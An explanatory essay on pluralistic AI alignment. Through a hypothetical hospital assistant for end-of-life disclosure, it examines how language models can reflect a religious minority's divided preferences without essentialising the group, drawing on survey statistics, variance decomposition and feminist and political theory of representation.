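# Representing a social group's values in AI alignment without essentialising the group

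## What it means to represent a group's values, and to essentialise the group

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about values, so one branch of the field, pluralistic alignment, tries to build systems that reflect differing values instead of one averaged set. Most of this research concerns language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In much of it, researchers pick a group, such as a country, a religion or an age bracket, and try to make a model reflect what its members think. This risks essentialising the group, a problem that philosophers and social psychologists studied long before chatbots existed. To essentialise a group is to treat its members as sharing a fixed nature that explains what they think.

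A hypothetical hospital gives its staff and patients an assistant, built on a language model, for questions about the end of life. Among patients from one religious minority, 60% want the doctor to tell their family first about a terminal diagnosis, and 40% want to be told first themselves. A nurse asks the assistant whom the doctor should tell first.

If the design left the group out, the assistant would fall back on whatever norm dominates its training and surroundings, so it would not be neutral. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point to evidence that many language models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy in perspective. Hira, Palnati and Bhakta (2025), in *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, report that physicians in Northern Europe often put the patient's autonomy before the family's involvement. An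 assistant with those defaults would impose the dominant norm on the 60% who want the family told first. Fixing this with a rule that members of this religion want the family told first would ignore the 40% who do not, and a patient whose sons were told before her cannot then be told first.

Real respondents split in much the same way. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, asked people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, who should first receive bad news about cancer. Of the 202 who answered in the group labelled cancer patients, 117 (58%) chose the patient and 82 (41%) chose a spouse or another close relative. This group almost certainly combines patients and relatives, because it includes 74 men, although the cancers are gynaecological, and its size matches the study's shares of patients and relatives added together. Answers also varied with the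 question. In the same group, 84% wanted the patient to know the diagnosis, but only 36% wanted the patient to know of a poor prognosis, and 43% agreed that a physician should withhold information when a family member asks.

One of the studies that Hira and colleagues review recommends asking each patient before there is a diagnosis to disclose, and no estimate of a group's values should override the patient's answer. But the assistant needs some basis for acting before it has that answer. It has to choose which options to offer, phrase the question without implying that one reply is the normal one, and suggest something to the staff when the patient is unconscious.

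### Three aims for a pluralistic model

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would accept it. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) The assistant would tell the nurse that many of these patients want the family to hear first and many want to hear first themselves, and explain the case for each. Somebody has to decide how much support an answer needs to be included. Three people in the Jeddah group chose a friend as the first to hear, and a response that gave their answer as much space as the others would create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest stating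 how much support each answer has.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer a question in a way that is faithful to a given attribute, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. An assistant can follow the value "the family should hear first", and a reader can check that it did, but it is unclear what answer would be faithful to a patient's religion. Sorensen and colleagues concede that disagreement may remain when the attribute is a population, and they warn that broad attributes risk flattening, which means showing less disagreement within a group than there is. This is a problem for the hospital because steering by group invites one answer per group.

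Distributional pluralism asks the model to give each answer as often as a population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for group g, and the right side is the frequency of that answer among the people concerned. The assistant would say "family first" in 60 conversations out of 100 and "patient first" in the other 40. At a bedside that is a lottery. For an administrator who wants to know how many patients will ask for a private first conversation, it is the right behaviour. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, ask developers to say why pluralism matters in a given application, and the hospital shows why they should: the choice among the three aims depends on the answer.

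Researchers have already applied all three aims to medicine. *VITAL* (2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of test items, for pluralism in healthcare. It has separate prompts for reflecting diverse values and perspectives, for reflecting a specified value, right or duty, and for matching the model's confidence scores to the real-world distribution of responses. According to *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which uses the benchmark, 15,340 of the 18,846 items test steering, and only 1,857 compare a model's output with how often people gave each answer. The prompts and the scoring both differ, so a good score on one aim is no evidence about the others. The Overton score measures coverage of the relevant values, the steering score measures agreement with the specified attribute, and the distributional score measures the distance between two distributions.

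### Whose judgments decide

If the developers say that their assistant represents the minority's values, their claim is incomplete until they name the people whose judgments could show it to be false. Wu and Bodhwani call these people the human reference and distinguish between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups.

They use an invented example to show why the choice of reference population matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model reverses these figures, assigning 20% to the first group and 80% to the second. Across both groups together, the actual and modelled shares of yes answers are both 50%, so the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) is zero. Within each group it is 0.6. Developers who chose the whole population as their reference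 could therefore report a perfect match even though the model is badly wrong about both groups.

The hospital could choose among adult members of the religion across the country, members now in its care, their relatives, and their clergy. These groups may well answer differently. For the same reason, the Jeddah survey's pooling of patients and relatives is a problem. They are the two interested parties in whether the patient or the family should hear first, and the 58% figure doesn't show what patients alone prefer.

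Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, some from neighbouring fields, and found that 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and a human reference based on observed people. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views inside a subgroup, which is the test needed to answer the nurse's question.

### Average, spread and collective position

Even when it is clear who "the group" refers to, "what the group values" is ambiguous. It may mean the members' average answer, either the mean or the median. If "family first" counts as 1 and "patient first" as 0, the mean is 0.6, a position that no patient holds. The median is 1, which does not reflect the 40% who answered "patient first".

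Representing a group's values may mean representing the spread of its members' preferences. The patients split 60 to 40, so the chance that two picked at random disagree is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. In a group that splits 95 to 5, the chance is 9.5%. Both groups have the same median, so a model that reports only "family first" treats them as identical. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a subgroup's mean as fundamentally easier to predict than the full distribution of judgments within it, and suggests this may be why attempts to imitate individual members have had mixed results. A model's success at predicting averages is therefore weak evidence that it captures the spread.

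Representing a group's values may instead mean representing a position that the group has adopted collectively. The minority's council might resolve, for example, that the hospital should ask every patient at admission whom to tell. Perhaps nobody chose that position in a survey with two options, and it could not be calculated from the survey answers. Political theorists such as Hanna Pitkin and Jane Mansbridge have studied whether such a body may speak for its members. The resolution also would not replace the spread of members' views. Wu and Bodhwani treat broad agreement and collective constitutions as worthwhile goals, but caution against assuming that they preserve the full distribution of disagreement.

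Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually aim for the average preference. People compare or rank responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from those comparisons to score the preferred responses higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Sorensen and colleagues object that this procedure treats human variation as noise. If the developers pool the patients' comparisons, the family-first response gets the higher score, and training pushes the assistant toward it for everybody.

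A persona prompt instructs a language model, without further training, to answer as a member of a particular group. Researchers then read the reply as a sign of what people in that group think. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes prompts that signal the group through a name ("Ms. Hernandez"), a description ("a Hispanic woman"), or a description combined with category labels, as on a form. With this method, the assistant can reflect the 60/40 split only if the model learned it from its training text. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that such prompts move a model's judgments closer to those of some groups and further from those of others.

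### Four errors under one name

Critics say of both techniques that they essentialise. Phillips (2010), in *What’s wrong with essentialism?*, was reluctant to use the word because it covers so many different faults, and she points out that a person can commit one while avoiding the rest. For a model of a group's values, four of them matter:

- assuming a shared inner nature, so that members are as they are because of something fixed in them;
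- assuming agreement, so that what most members think becomes what all of them think;
- exaggerating difference, so that the group stands further from other people than it does;
- treating the label as the reason, so that members hold a view because they are members.

The sentence "Sixty per cent of these patients want the family told first because of their religion" treats a group label as the reason for a preference, though nobody has asked the patients for their reasons. It does this without assuming that all the patients agree, comparing them with other patients, or necessarily supposing that they share an inner nature, since people join religions, reinterpret them and leave. Some of the patients may be following religious teaching. Others may have watched a parent receive bad news alone, or may doubt that they would follow a doctor speaking their second language. The teaching itself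 may support more than one approach. Malli and colleagues describe religious guidance as one source of the family's central role in Saudi medical decisions, but they also cite Quranic verses in support of truthful, compassionate speech to patients.

Careful writers make the mistake of treating a culture as the holder of a view. Hira and colleagues, for example, state in their review that "each culture has its own unique views on death and dying". Phillips objects to this way of talking because it treats culture as the explanation for people's conduct. The review describes Japan, Taiwan and Korea as family-centred, but a survey in it found that palliative-care physicians in Japan and Taiwan favoured telling the patient first, while those in Korea favoured telling the family first.

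The claim "All of these patients want the family told first" has a different fault. It assumes agreement and gives no cause. Exaggeration is easiest to see when two groups are compared. *Preferences of the Saudi Population in Breaking Bad Medical News* cites a study in Togo in which 64% of Muslim participants and 37% of Christian participants preferred not to disclose a diagnosis to the patient. The 27-point gap is large, but "Muslims withhold and Christians disclose" is still wrong about more than a third of each group.

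In *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000) collected ratings of forty categories on nine elements of essentialism. The elements fell into two independent dimensions: how far people see a category as a natural kind, and how far they see it as a coherent entity with a core. A person can therefore see a religion as cohesive and uniform without seeing it as a natural kind.

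Phillips's own list of faults includes policing, which means telling people that they do not really belong because they lack the supposedly defining trait. An assistant could easily do this in conversation, for example by treating a patient's wish to hear first as a departure from her community's values. Phillips considers policing the most plainly wrong of the meanings she discusses.

Survey data can expose only some of these errors. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for two numerical signs of identity essentialism. One is too little variation within groups, which corresponds to assumed agreement, and the other is too much separation between groups, which corresponds to exaggerated difference. Comparing percentages would not catch a model that reproduced the 60/40 split exactly but still told the nurse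 that deference to family is in these patients' nature.

### Whether the label itself is at fault

A stricter view holds that any use of a group label essentialises, however good the statistics. Its best argument concerns the choice of category. Phillips, drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, argues that societies, rather than nature, determine which distinctions between people matter. When the hospital sorts patients by religion, it has already decided that religion matters more than age, language or past experience with doctors. Phillips cites the anthropologist Gerd Baumann's study of Southall, London, where politicians and policy makers divided residents into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Many older residents identified more with a region such as Punjab or with a particular Caribbean island, and some younger ones with a new Asian identity that cut across the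 religions. People also come to describe themselves using such labels, which makes the mistake hard to correct. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, criticises persona prompts on similar grounds, arguing that an instruction to act as a "Black woman" treats the label as if it described an innate, static and homogeneous group.

Neither Phillips nor Lin concludes that we should abandon labels. Lin rejects identity-blindness because race, gender and class shape people's experience. Phillips observes that denying difference has problems of its own, because the claim that everyone is fundamentally the same can suggest that a minority loses nothing by adopting the dominant group's practices. Feminists met this problem early, and *Essentialism and anti-essentialism in feminist philosophy* (2004) argues that their widespread rejection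 of essentialism threatened to undermine feminist politics, which must be able to speak of women in order to act for them. Likewise, if the hospital keeps no record of religion, it cannot discover that its staff routinely go against the wishes of 60% of one group of patients.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the label is used for. Wu and Bodhwani find group labels most defensible for defining a reference population and auditing a model against it, and object to using them to assume a canonical group viewpoint. On that view, the hospital may use religion to find patients, ask them what they want, and check whether the assistant serves them worse than others, but it may not infer what a patient wants from her religion. Some methods fall between these two uses. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) keeps the labels but has a model generate several perspectives within each group before combining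 them. This avoids a single group view, but the variety within the group is estimated by the model rather than reported by members.

It seems better to use labels only to find people and ask them what they value, since this doesn't require assuming that everyone under a label agrees. The objection about categories still applies, however. A hospital that surveys its patients by religion will find differences between religious groups, but may never learn that grouping patients by age or language would have been more informative.

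## Deciding whether the group is the right unit, and how finely to divide it

A "group" can be a congregation that meets every week or everyone who ticked the same box on an admission form. Ticking a box is much weaker evidence of shared values than attending a congregation, so the hospital should know which kind of group it has before it surveys patients by religion.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Gender as Seriality* (1994), distinguished groups from series to solve a problem in feminism. Feminists need to speak of women as a collective, because otherwise the disadvantages that come from how a society is organised look like individual bad luck. But every list of traits that women supposedly share leaves some women out, and feminists have often treated the experience of white, heterosexual, middle-class women as everyone's. Young took the distinction from Jean-Paul Sartre.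 Members of a group recognise one another and take on a project together. Members of a series need not do either, and are connected only because the same objects, rules and habits shape what they can do.

Sartre's example of a series is a bus queue. The people in it may have different goals and unrelated histories, but they all want the same bus and follow the same custom of waiting for it. If the bus doesn't come, the series may start to turn into a group as people complain to one another, ask somebody to phone the company or talk about sharing a taxi.

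Young argues that women are a series. Pronouns, clothes, toilet doors, the division of work between the sexes and the expectation of heterosexuality place people in the category, and each woman has to deal with them. One woman may use the expected role to get what she wants, while another may reject it and love women. Membership therefore limits what a person can do but doesn't determine her aims or her sense of who she is. Young thinks race and nationality can be understood in the same way.

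Religion fits less neatly. Young remarks that people rarely question whether religious groups exist, since such groups usually have traditions in common. The minority's council and congregations are groups in Sartre's sense, but the patients on the hospital's register are a series. The box on the form determines which chaplain visits and which meals arrive, and it may lead a doctor to look for the patient's son before speaking. A man who stopped practising decades ago and ticked the box out of habit gets the same treatment. The register is thus a fair guide to how the hospital treats a patient and a poor guide to what he wants. (In later work on political representation, Young separates the perspective that people gain from a shared position from the opinions they hold.)

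### Whether the essentialism has only moved

Nielsen (2020), in *Identity Politics and the Problem of Essentialism*, objects that Young has shifted the essentialism from women to objects. Nielsen asks why tampons and cosmetics help to define the series "women" when chainsaws, footballs and beer do not. If the answer is that women use them, the definition relies on the category it was supposed to define. If the objects alone determine membership, everybody who wears make-up belongs to the series, and Nielsen doubts that a collective without borders is of any practical use.

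Alison Stone, in *Essentialism and anti-essentialism in feminist philosophy*, instead criticises Young's appeal to social structures. Young holds that normative heterosexuality and a sexual division of labour organise the lives of all women, but concedes that the content of that division varies between societies. Stone replies that expectations which vary this much cannot unite all women in one category. If the expectations were the same everywhere, Young would be making a universal claim about women after all.

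This argument is strong against a category that has to cover every society, but much weaker against the patients of one hospital, where a single form sorts people and anyone can read it. Saying that everyone who ticks the box gets a visit from a particular chaplain is still a generalisation, but it is about what an institution does, and the hospital can check it. That is why generalising about people's circumstances instead of their nature is real progress.

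Nielsen's objection still applies, though less strongly. Whoever designed the form had some idea of the religion in mind and may have grouped several traditions under one option. Someone also has to decide who counts as a member, and the survey result may depend on whether that includes converts or people who no longer practise.

Stone herself proposes defining women by a shared history, which she calls a genealogy. Each woman takes over existing ideas of femininity and alters them to suit her situation, so two women far apart in this history may have nothing in common except the chain of women between them. This description also fits a religious tradition well, and it gives a developer no reason to expect everyone who has inherited the tradition to give the same answer.

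### When members choose to speak as one

A group's members sometimes deliberately present themselves as more united than they are. This is usually called strategic essentialism, a term from the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak. As Stone describes it, its defenders accept that women have no common nature or social situation, but want feminists to act in limited contexts as if women did, because people who identify with one another can act together. Stone's example is the philosopher Luce Irigaray, who claimed that women's bodily rhythms attune them to nature, so that disasters such as Chernobyl harm them particularly. The claim is doubtful as a description, but it may still unite women against pollution.

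Stone doubts that the strategy works even for members. People who organise around fictitious common ground may end up fighting a problem that affects only the most privileged of them. The feminist theorist Denise Riley had defended the fiction by arguing that the world already behaves as if women were a single group. Stone replies that if institutions did treat all women alike, women would share a good deal of experience, and their unity would no longer be a fiction.

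Even if the strategy is justified for members, that doesn't justify an outside developer using it. Suppose the minority's council campaigns for family rooms on the wards with the slogan "In our community, the family hears first". Members can back the slogan while knowing that 40% of them want something else, and they can drop it once the rooms are built. If a developer writes the same sentence into the assistant, the nurse who reads it doesn't know that it began as a slogan. Her patient may never have supported the campaign, and the sentence stays in the software after the campaign ends.

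The assistant may report that the council has asked for family rooms, and why, but it should not repeat the slogan as a fact about patients. A language model can make this mistake without anyone intending it, because it learns from public text, and campaigners probably write more of that text than the members who disagree with them.

### How much of the variation the label explains

A label may matter a great deal for one question and hardly at all for the next, so the hospital should test it question by question. The law of total variance splits the spread of answers into a part inside groups and a part between them:

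Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

Y is a patient's answer and G is the group label. E[Var(Y | G)] is the average variance within groups, and Var(E[Y | G]) is the variance of the group averages. Dividing the variance of the group averages by the total variance of Y gives the share of the variation that the label explains. "Explains" is used here in the statistical sense, which doesn't imply causation.

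Suppose equal numbers of members and other patients rate, from 1 to 10, how much they want their family told first. Members average 6 and other patients average 5, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The variance within each group is 2² = 4. Each group's average lies 0.5 from the overall average of 5.5, so the variance between groups is 0.5² = 0.25. The label therefore explains 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, of the total variance.

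If the scores follow normal distributions, a random member of the group scores higher than a random patient outside the group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups had the same distribution. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83. A guess at a patient's score would typically be off by 2.06 points without knowing her religion and by 2.00 points with it.

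Group differences that look large in a headline can predict individuals' answers just as poorly. With equal numbers of Muslim and Christian participants, the 27-point gap in the Togolese study cited earlier would account for about 7% of the variance in their answers.

The label can still be useful when the share is small. On the same assumptions, 6.7% of members score above 9, against 2.3% of other patients, so members are almost three times as likely to wish very strongly for the family to hear first. A hospital should know this when planning its family rooms, even though it is little help in predicting what an individual patient wants.

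The share also depends on the mix of people in the sample. If a fraction p of the patients are members and the two averages differ by d, the between-group variance is p(1 − p)d². If members were only 5% of the patients, the same one-point gap would explain about 1% of the variation. The measure therefore understates how distinctive a small minority is. The hospital should keep the mix constant when it compares questions and also look at the gap between the averages.

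It can run the same calculation for age, language and past experience with doctors, if it has recorded them. This partly addresses the worry that a survey by religion will find only religious differences. The important figure is how much more of the variation religion explains once the other facts are known. If religion explains 6% of the variation overall but only 1% among patients who speak the same language, a good interpreter may help these patients more than any rule about families.

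The test will also identify questions that members and other patients answer alike, and the hospital should keep those results. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model that portrays the two groups as differing on such questions is amplifying a stereotype.

### Combining labels until people agree

If one label explains little, several together may explain more. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, apply this idea to the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions about values to people in many countries. They measure disagreement with Shannon entropy,

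H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of people who give each answer and the sum runs over all the answers. Entropy is zero when everybody agrees, and it is highest when the answers are evenly spread. The hospital's 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.67, close to the two-answer maximum of 0.69, while a 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.20.

Nearly half of the survey's questions had an entropy above 1.0 among respondents in the United States. Entropy is calculated here with natural logarithms, so a question needs at least three possible answers to exceed 1.0. A model told to answer "as an American" therefore has no typical answer to give on many of the questions. Zhu and colleagues also ranked personal attributes by how much each helped to predict people's answers, and religion, income or occupation often ranked above country. This ranking only compares the attributes with one another, so it doesn't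 show that any of them explains much of the total variation.

Their method describes each respondent by eleven attributes: country, gender, age band, marital status, parenthood, income bracket, occupation, type of employer, education, religion and language. If respondents who match on all eleven disagree at all on a question, the researchers drop that profile for that question. They use the remaining data, 56,152 samples from ten countries, to train language models through reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its answer matches the survey's.

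On profiles absent from the training data, an eight-billion-parameter model trained in this way chose the right answer 48.6% of the time, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o at 48.5%. This is respectable for a small model, but even with eleven facts about a person, it was wrong more often than right. Accuracy was lowest on the questions that divided people most, with a correlation of −0.86 between entropy and accuracy across questions.

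The strict filter seemed to help. A four-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% with it, and 46.5% when the researchers kept profiles whose members disagreed and used the majority answer. But they drew the test profiles from the same filtered data, so the comparison doesn't show how either version handles people who match on every attribute and still disagree.

The filter could also test consensus for only about 32.8% of the samples, the ones that shared a profile with another respondent. The rest had unique profiles and passed automatically, because there was no other answer to compare them with. Zhu and colleagues call the surviving profiles "high-consensus", but most of them contain only one person's answer.

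Where several people share a profile, the more of them the hospital asks, the less likely that combination is to survive the filter. Suppose patients match on every attribute and each has an independent 60% chance of answering "family first". Two of them will all agree 52% of the time, five will 9% of the time, and ten will less than 1% of the time. The combinations that survive also over-represent the majority view. When five such patients all agree, they agree on "family first" in 88% of cases, although only 60% of patients hold that view.

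Data like these still include patients who want to be told first, because patients with unique profiles keep their answers. But the model then learns to associate each answer with a type of person. If a widowed shopkeeper wants to be told first and a married shopkeeper wants her family told, the model links the difference to marital status, whether or not that affected their answers. It therefore represents disagreement within a group as a difference between groups.

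The training instructions encourage this by having the model relate the question to each attribute before it answers, while the reward depends only on the format and the final choice. Nobody compares the model's reasoning with the reasons respondents would give. In one example, the trained model explains a Chinese woman's wish to make her parents proud by citing Confucian culture, but she may have had quite different reasons.

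Zhu and colleagues tested how heavily their models rely on one label, income, by switching it between high and low in 5,446 pairs of otherwise identical profiles. On questions unrelated to money, such as religion and trust, the trained models changed their answers less often than the untrained ones. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their profiles capture social roles, not individuals with their own experiences.

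Disagreement among similar people, which the filter treats as noise, is the survey's most useful finding for the hospital. If patients who match on eleven characteristics still disagree about who should be told first, a twelfth question on the admission form is unlikely to predict what each patient wants, so staff have to ask.

### What finer division costs

Subdividing a group can reveal differences that broad categories hide. Suppose that 80% of the minority's older women and younger men want the family told first, but only 40% of its older men and younger women do. If the four subgroups are equal in size, the figure is 60% for women, men, older patients and younger patients alike. The differences would therefore appear only if a survey reported results for age and sex combined (intersectional categories) rather than separately.

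Some feminists proposed replacing "women" with narrower categories, such as Black women or working-class women. Young thought this useful for drawing attention to differences, but pointed out that Black women may be Haitian or Jamaican, poor or working-class, lesbian or elderly. Critics can call each new category arbitrary too, until only individuals are left. Narrow categories can also hide relations that cut across them. In Young's example, a working-class woman's harasser at work may be a middle-class professional, so comparing her only with working-class men misses part of her situation.

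Survey subgroups become too small for reliable estimates long before they narrow to individuals. Two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and five religions make 160 subgroups. Spread evenly, 1,000 respondents leave about six in each. The 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 is about 39 points either way, compared with 3 points for the whole sample, and the usual formula is unreliable with so few people. A result of 60% in one subgroup is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of its members.

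The minority's own cells would have even fewer respondents. If its members are 5% of the sample, only 50 people are divided among 32 cells. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points in all 160 cells would take more than 15,000 respondents, spread evenly across the cells.

Cells with few people also show differences that are due only to chance. If the hospital assigned 1,000 patients to 160 cells at random, the cells would still "explain" about 16% of the variation in their scores, because averages of about six people vary by chance. That is more than twice the share that religion explained in the earlier example. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report cell sizes, compare coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and test their models on combinations of attributes that they held back.

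### Partial pooling

The hospital doesn't have to choose between trusting six people completely and ignoring them. Partial pooling combines a subgroup's own average with the average of a larger group:

estimate = w × (subgroup average) + (1 − w) × (larger group's average),

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of people asked in the subgroup, σ² is the variance among its members, and τ² is the variance of the subgroups' true averages around the larger group's average. The weight w rises as the hospital asks more people in the subgroup and as the subgroups' true averages differ more.

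The minority's average is 6, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose its subgroups' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If six older women average 8, their weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 4/6), or 0.27, and the estimate for older women is 6.5. If 60 older women averaged 8, the weight would be 0.79 and the estimate 7.6. In practice, the hospital has to estimate τ² from the same survey, which is hard to do well with few subgroups.

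The method assumes that the subgroups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the hospital has no reason to expect one of them to be further from the average than another. It then treats their true averages as draws from one common distribution, usually a normal one. This is often reasonable, but it fails for a subgroup that really is unusual, such as recent arrivals from a region with different customs. If their true average is 9 and the hospital has asked six of them, the estimate will be about 6.8. The method distorts estimates most for small, distinctive subgroups, which are the ones the hospital divided the group to represent.

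The estimate also depends on which larger group is used for pooling. Pooling older women with other members of the minority pulls their estimate towards 6, while pooling them with all patients pulls it towards the majority's preference, which may be the norm the hospital was trying not to impose. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups, provided researchers state its assumptions.

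If the hospital knows something relevant about a subgroup, it can pool its estimate for the subgroup towards a prediction based on that knowledge, such as the average for patients who arrived recently. Interviewing 50 more people from the subgroup would be better, but more expensive.

### Sorting people by something else

Much of the appeal of demographic labels is that they are easy to record. The hospital could instead sort patients by what they say they value. If a patient has said "I don't want to make decisions alone", the hospital learns more from that statement than from her religion. Researchers call a short summary of such statements or past choices a value profile. A profile can also mislead, since the same patient may want company at the first conversation but still want to hear the result before her brother does. However, she can read her profile and correct it, which she cannot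 do with a statistical estimate of the average for her religion.

Another option is to divide the group by role. Patients, relatives, nurses and clergy see disclosure from different positions, and the Jeddah survey lost this information when it combined patients with relatives. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a role may reflect responsibilities in a situation rather than a stable preference. A woman may want to hear her mother's diagnosis before her mother does, and ten years later insist on hearing her own first. If the assistant classifies her only as a relative, it will misjudge what she wants when she becomes the patient.

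People also sort themselves into congregations, patients' associations and online forums. Joining a community is better evidence of a shared outlook than ticking a box on a form, and a community that meets is a group in Sartre's sense. But the people who join are not typical. For example, a forum for relatives of cancer patients attracts people who want to be involved in decisions. Representing people through their communities would also leave out patients who don't belong to one.

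Finally, the hospital could derive the groups from patients' answers. Statistical methods can find clusters of patients with similar preferences, whatever their religion. Patients in one cluster might want a private first conversation and their family present at the second. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster which predicts choices well may not correspond to any stable value or social group. They suggest checking whether the same clusters appear when researchers resample the data, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything to simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. A name such as "traditional families" would bring the stereotype back, and Wu and Bodhwani also want people, not only statistics, to confirm any name that researchers give a cluster.

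Even with good clusters, the hospital would need its record of religion to check how staff treat the minority. Clusters are also politically weaker than a congregation, because their members don't know they belong to one and so can't complain about what the assistant says about it.

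## When shared membership qualifies someone to speak for a group

Suppose the hospital decides that the religious minority is the right unit after all. It invites a woman from the minority to join the team that designs the assistant, and she tells her colleagues that the family should hear a terminal diagnosis first. She belongs to the group, and 60% of its patients agree with her, but that doesn't yet mean she speaks for them. Political theorists have argued for decades about when membership of a group qualifies a person to represent it, mostly with parliaments in mind.

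### Four views of representation

Discussions of representation usually start with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing as making present again. Pitkin distinguished four views of what this involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* attributes many disagreements about representatives to differences over which view people hold.

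Whether the woman on the design team represents the patients depends on which of these views is used. On the formalistic view, it depends on how she got her position and whether the patients can sanction her. The hospital chose her and only the hospital can dismiss her, so she hardly represents them at all. On the symbolic view, she represents them if they accept her as standing for them, which nobody has checked. On the descriptive view, she represents them to the extent that she resembles them in appearance, interests or experience. On the substantive view, she has to act in their interest, and a doctor from outside the minority might do that better, for instance by persuading the hospital to ask every patient at admission.

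Pitkin thought that the descriptive view leaves out much of a representative's work, since it has "no room" for leadership, initiative or creative action. Young later wrote more bluntly that similarity to constituents "says nothing about what the representative does". Pitkin also saw a tension between resemblance and accountability, because constituents can call a representative to account for her actions but hardly for being the person she is.

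Some of the early evidence supported the critics. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) cites Irene Diamond's study of women legislators in New Hampshire, which had the highest percentage of them of any American state. The job paid $200 a year in 1972 and few people competed for it, so it attracted many older homemakers who did not want a political career. Most of these legislators did not see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded that electing more of them would not necessarily do more for Black Americans' tangible interests.

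Mansbridge accepts this evidence. She agrees that a representative's main job is to serve people's substantive interests, and that we should judge descriptive representation primarily by whether it helps representatives do so. She answers the question in her title with a "contingent yes", meaning that descriptive representation helps in some circumstances and not in others.

### Why discussion needs likeness more than voting does

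Legislatures deliberate to work out which policies are good for whom and whether interests conflict, and they aggregate conflicting interests by voting. Mansbridge argues that deliberation needs descriptive representation far more than aggregation does.

After the US Congress required the citizens on certain health advisory boards to be broadly representative of the local population, James Morone and Theodore Marmor jokingly asked in 1981 whether left-handers and redheads should have seats too. Mansbridge takes the question seriously. She thinks left-handers should have a voice when their perspective is relevant, as it is in the design of surgical instruments. If the matter only needs a vote, a right-handed politician who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers can represent them well enough. In a discussion, right-handers can contribute a lot of what they have learned from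 reading and from living with left-handers, but a left-handed surgeon can also answer questions that nobody thought of before the meeting.

Mansbridge thinks that in practice disadvantaged groups often need representatives in proportion to their numbers, although in theory one member is enough to bring a fact or a point of view into a discussion. Several members can develop ideas together and sit on more committees, and they are more willing to voice an unpopular view when other members are present.

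Her most important reason is that members disagree. She gives the example of two Black congressmen. William Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. Having both men in Congress represented African Americans far more richly than having only one would have.

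The same holds for the hospital's design team. Its one adviser from the minority can report that 40% of the patients want to hear first, but she may not be able to argue for that choice as one of those patients would.

### Four contexts in which it helps

Mansbridge describes four contexts where the benefits of descriptive representation are most likely to outweigh its drawbacks. Where there is mistrust or an issue is new, it improves substantive representation by improving discussion. Where a group has a history of exclusion or little faith in government, it has other kinds of benefits.

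Mistrust often follows when one group has dominated another. The dominant group tends not to listen, and the subordinate group tends not to confide. People with similar experiences can read one another's signals and need fewer words. Claudine Gay found that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found no such effect, so shared membership does not ease communication equally for every group. Mansbridge suggests that the barriers to communication between men and women may be smaller than those between races or classes.

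Mansbridge illustrates the harm mistrust can do with the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. Birch Bayh, a sympathetic senator with a powerful committee post, suggested wording based on the existing Fourteenth Amendment. The campaigners distrusted him, especially after he assigned them a young male staffer who reportedly described them as "hysterical". They rejected the wording as too weak. The amendment later failed, partly because people were unsure what it would do, and Mansbridge believes Bayh's wording would have removed much of that uncertainty. She thinks a powerful woman in the Senate might have persuaded the campaigners to accept it. Nobody can test this claim, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

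Mansbridge calls voters' interests uncrystallised when an issue is new and the parties have no position on it and the candidates have made no promises about it. Voters then do best to choose someone likely to react as they would. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, argued vehemently against the amendment, and enough of her colleagues changed their minds to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned it in her campaign. Mansbridge thinks Moseley-Braun's experience made her notice the flag and take offence at it, and helped her find the words to persuade other senators.

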